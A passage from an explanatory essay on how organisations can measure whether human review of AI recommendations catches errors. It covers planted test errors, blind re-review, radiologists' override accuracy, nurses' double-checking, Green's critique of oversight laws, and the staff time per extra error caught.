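or about 12 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 23% and 47%. That rules out the random panel, but it can't show whether the group does better or worse than a single reviewer who catches 40%. Halving the margin would take four times as many seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%, an office would need nearly 390 seeds before the change and as many after it.

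The result also depends on which errors the office plants. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants spotted or avoided a median of six of eight planted problems. But only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug, while 95% drew up the correct volume. A test made up mostly of one kind of problem would have given the same people very different scores.

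Past mistakes by the AI make realistic seeds, but somebody has already found them. The test leaves out errors that nobody can see, so it may overstate the catch rate. Reviewers may also become more alert if seeds are much more common than real errors. Adding sixty seeds to 10,000 cases would hardly change a 5% error rate, but if the AI made only ten errors, the seeds would outnumber them six to one.

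A panel that rejected everything would catch all 60 seeds, so the office also has to measure how often reviewers reject recommendations known to be correct. It should count a seed as caught only if the reviewers identify what is wrong with it. For example, a housing panel that sends back the refusal because of a missing signature hasn't noticed the insurance payout.

### Seeding errors in live decisions

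A planted error must not harm anyone if reviewers miss it. If the housing office changed a real family's recommendation from "grant" to "refuse" and the panel failed to notice, the test could cost that family a home. Using fictional applicants avoids this risk, provided the software withdraws their files after the last approval and before anyone acts on them. Hospitals have to use simulations, because no such safeguard would make it acceptable to put the wrong drug in a real patient's tray. However, people may check harder in a simulation than on an ordinary shift.

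Real applicants still have to wait while the panel reads fictional files. At 20 minutes each, 60 files would take 20 hours. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend learning whether the review works, but an office with a long queue for emergency housing should spread the fictional files out over time.

Seeding errors also deceives the reviewers. The office can tell them beforehand that it will plant errors, but not when, and use the results to improve the procedure rather than to punish individuals. Avoiding punishment has a practical reason as well as a moral one, because reviewers who expect to be punished for missing a planted error can protect themselves by rejecting more recommendations, including good ones.

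### Re-reviewing a sample blind

An office can ask someone who has seen neither the AI's answer nor the panel's decision to judge a sample of finished cases. This tests the panel on real errors instead of planted ones. It works only if the second judgement is more reliable than the first, preferably because it uses better evidence, such as a call to the applicant's employer. Otherwise, if both reviews made the same mistake, the office would count the decision as correct.

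Even a re-reviewer who makes no mistakes needs a large sample to tell a careful panel from a random one, because most of what either panel approves is correct. Suppose the office rechecks 500 approved recommendations from each of the two panels in the table. The careful panel's sample would contain about 16 errors on average, and the random panel's 25. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so 1,000 rechecks might fail to show which panel was reading the files.

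Rechecking the overrides as well solves much of the problem, since 180 of the careful panel's 200 overrides were right, compared with only ten of the other panel's. The office can then estimate the catch rate by dividing the correct overrides by all the errors, caught and missed. For the careful panel, finding 16 errors in a sample of 500 approvals suggests about 314 among all 9,800, which gives a catch rate of 180/(180 + 314), or 36%. This estimate is still rough, because another sample of 500 from the same panel could easily contain from 8 to 24 errors, which would put the catch rate between 28% and 53%.

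The European Union paper points out that sampling finds mistakes after they have done harm, and doesn't help people whose cases nobody rechecks. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is unsure. An office that does this has to adjust for the extra sampling when it calculates the overall error rate, or the AI will look worse than it is.

### How often overrides are right

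Rechecking only the overrides takes less work and can produce impressive figures. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI in about 2% of cases and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those overrides.

*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Northwell Health in New York, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers compared radiologists' readings of 32,501 scans with the output of a tool made by Aidoc. The radiologists and the tool agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Specialists reviewed every disagreement and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them, including 85.6% of those where only the AI had reported a clot and 89.8% of those where only the radiologist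 had.

"Overrode" slightly overstates what the radiologists did. The study counted disagreements, and a radiologist who found a clot that the AI had missed may have read the scan well without considering the AI's answer and rejecting it. The disagreements are still good evidence that these radiologists were not rubber-stamping. They corrected the AI in roughly 630 scans and were wrong to disagree in about 80.

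But the study can't establish a catch rate, because the specialists reviewed only the disagreements. If the AI and the radiologist both missed a clot, the error wasn't counted. The two agreed on about 31,800 scans. If 2% of those readings were wrong, the radiologists would have caught only half of the AI's errors. The reported sensitivity of 99.2% for radiologists working with the AI seems to leave out these shared errors too, since counting every agreed reading as correct gives the same figure when calculated from the other published percentages.

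A panel's overrides can therefore be accurate even if it catches very few errors. A panel that overrides ten of the 10,000 recommendations and is right every time has a perfect record on this measure but misses the other 490 errors.

Experts' overrides aren't always this good either. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could consult an AI when looking for fractures disagreed with it in 144 of 1,143 cases. The AI was right in 1,075 cases and the radiologists in 1,067, which implies that the radiologists were right in 68 of the disagreements, or 47%. They missed more fractures than the AI did but raised fewer false alarms, so whether their disagreements did harm depends on which mistake matters more.

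Disagreement by several people may be a better sign of review. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 cases and were right in 76. But most readers judged these cases alike, so they may also have been easier.

Later events can sometimes settle who was right, but they can be hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both radiologist and AI found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked. These patients may also be atypical, since only 3.8% of those scanned with AI had a second scan that soon, and doctors presumably had a reason to order it.

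### Time and activity logs

Software can easily record how long reviewers keep a file open. Very short times are good evidence of rubber-stamping, since nobody can read a 40-page application in five seconds. Long times are much weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been answering the phone, and an experienced reviewer may need less time than a careless beginner.

Logs of what people click on have similar problems. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often radiologists hovered the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who hovered over 8% of alerts and those who hovered over 45% both accepted 81% of the AI's positive findings. Those in between, who hovered over 26%, accepted 91%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the AI and the 45% group was vetting it closely. If so, opposite habits produced the same agreement rate, and a manager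 would need both the hover rate and the agreement rate to suspect it.

### Judgements before and after the AI's answer

The agreement rates in Catalan prisons could not show whether reviewers were deferring or actually agreed. An organisation can tell the difference by recording each reviewer's judgement before showing them the AI's answer and again afterwards.

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 cases before and after seeing AI recommendations that the office knows to be wrong. If the reviewer gets 60 right at first and 40 afterwards, the AI's answers have led them to abandon at least 20 correct judgements. If they get 40 right both times, the AI may have had no effect, and the office should look for better evidence or a more skilled reviewer rather than a remedy for automation bias. Repeating the test with correct recommendations shows how often reviewers reject good advice.

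Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. However, 20 of the 22 also used novices, so there is less evidence on how the design works with professionals. The design also takes more time, and asking for a first answer can change the behaviour it is meant to measure, since people may cling to that answer or put little effort into it. The office would then be measuring a procedure it doesn't normally use, unless it always asked for a first answer.

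For a group, the before-and-after records can also show whether the AI makes members' judgments more alike. In the study of children's fractures, a measure of agreement between radiologists on each examination rose from 0.52 without AI to 0.74 with it. That rise is welcome if the AI helped them all find the same fracture, but some of it may come from radiologists deferring to the AI.

### Nurses who check each other's work

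Medicine has a much older rule that two people must check. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, a study that did not involve AI, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the dose with the patient's records to find errors.

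Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. The nurses carried out a full double check on 93.5% of them, so a compliance audit would have looked excellent. But only 36 checks, or 1.0%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, such as which drug to expect. The researchers call this a primed check.

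Doses that received a mandatory double check did not have a significantly lower error rate than doses that missed a required check. The odds of an error were 11% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to test whether independence would have helped.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. Those doses did have 29% lower odds of an error. Perhaps people check properly when they have a reason to. The nurses who volunteered may also have been more careful in general, or had more time, and an observational study can't separate these explanations.

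Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Nearly all of those hours went into primed checks, so time spent is poor evidence of independent review.

The 1% figure may be unusually low. *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) found independent checks for about 30% of doses in another children's hospital. But *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that good evidence that double-checking helps is still lacking, partly because studies often count a signature as a check. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a shortage of second nurses among the reasons nurses skip the procedure, and notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

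Some nurses have a sensible objection to the rule itself. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* quotes one who saw no reason to recheck an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The researchers called the second signatures on these wards "performative at best". In Britain, Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) sets out a trial run of dropping unnecessary double checks, which would free nurses' time.

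### Green's case against human-oversight policies

If nobody measures whether reviewers catch errors, a review requirement may do harm by making people feel safe. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this argument after examining 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

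Green thinks all three approaches fail for the same basic reason. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs everything. Discretion helps only if people use it on the right cases, and Green cites experiments in which they mostly did not. The documents that call for meaningful review don't define it, and the features they recommend, such as explanations of the algorithm's output, have often failed to help people spot its mistakes.

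Green also concludes from this that oversight policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about a tool's errors by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed a poor investigation rather than face recognition, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the technology.

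Green illustrates the circularity with an example from Wisconsin. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing provided they used their own discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and then it can change them wrongly.

Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign of real review. Green objects to this, arguing that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases and that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that needs constant correction. A panel that rejects files at random supports the first objection, since it could meet any override target by rejecting more files.

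The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. When the Northwell radiologists disagreed with an AI, they were usually right, and Green mentions a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the evidence for Green's conclusion concerns predictions about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where reviewers have little to check. Green also accepts that better training and procedures could improve oversight, but says how much is an open question.

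The proposed remedy holds up fairly well against these objections. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human review works, and get democratic approval. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them could supply part of that evidence.

### Reasons to review besides catching errors

Review can be worth having even if it catches few errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* argues that the EU's AI Act focuses too much on reducing risk and neglects other purposes, such as making decisions more transparent and letting people contest them. A family refused housing can ask an officer to explain the decision and check the bank statement again. A court or a manager can also question a named reviewer.

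These benefits depend on what the reviewer can do. In-Mind warns that people trust an AI more when a human is involved, even if that human can't explain or change its decisions. An office should therefore test for each benefit separately, for example by counting how many appeals get a fresh hearing and how many change the result. A panel that catches few errors but reopens cases properly is still useful, and the office should describe it as a way to reopen cases rather than as quality control.

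The ability to halt the system may matter most. Suppose 100 of the 500 errors come from mistaking insurance payouts for income, and the panel catches 36% of them. If it can only reject individual files, 64 of these errors get through. If it can halt all such refusals once it has caught five, it will do so after about 14 errors on average, about nine of which will have got through. This works only if somebody tracks the reasons for rejections and has the authority to halt the system.

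None of this necessarily requires a group. One officer can explain a decision, reopen it or halt the system, and it is easier to hold one person responsible than three who each relied on the others. The European Union paper cites an argument for several reviewers from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who says collective decisions can dilute one person's bias or bad incentives but accepts that they don't guarantee competence.

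### The cost of each extra error caught

An office that knows its catch rate can work out how much staff time a panel takes for each extra error it catches. Suppose 10,000 recommendations contain 500 errors, and one reviewer catches 40% of them while a panel catches 50%. The panel catches 250 errors instead of 200. If the panel takes 20 extra minutes of staff time per case, that adds about 3,333 hours in total, or 67 hours for each of the 50 extra errors caught.

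The general formula for the extra time per extra error is

t/(e × g)

where t is the extra time per case, e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and g is the gain in the catch rate. Here it gives 20/(0.05 × 0.10), or 4,000 minutes. If the AI improved until only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, the same panel would need 333 hours for each extra error. A panel that was worth its cost when the office bought the system may not be worth it after a few upgrades.

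The panel also delays decisions. If it adds one day to each, people wait a combined 200 extra days for each additional error caught. The wait could be much longer if reviewers are already close to capacity, as with senior approval of code.

False rejections also add to the time spent per extra error caught. For each percentage point the panel adds to the false rejection rate, it rejects 95 more correct recommendations, or about two for every extra error caught. If the rate rose by five points and each mistaken rejection took two hours to correct, that would add 19 hours per extra error caught, bringing the total to 86. That total would not include the harm to a family that waits longer for a home it should have had.

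Whether 86 hours is too much depends on the error. It may be a small amount of work to prevent a wrongful imprisonment, but it is far too much to catch a misfiled expense claim. The office can often get most of the benefit with less work. Suppose it can identify 2,000 cases that contain 300 of the 500 errors, perhaps because the applicants have irregular incomes. Sending only those to the panel would catch 30 of the 50 extra errors at about 22 hours each, not counting delay and false rejections. Catching the other 20 would require sending the remaining 8,000 cases, at 133 hours per error.
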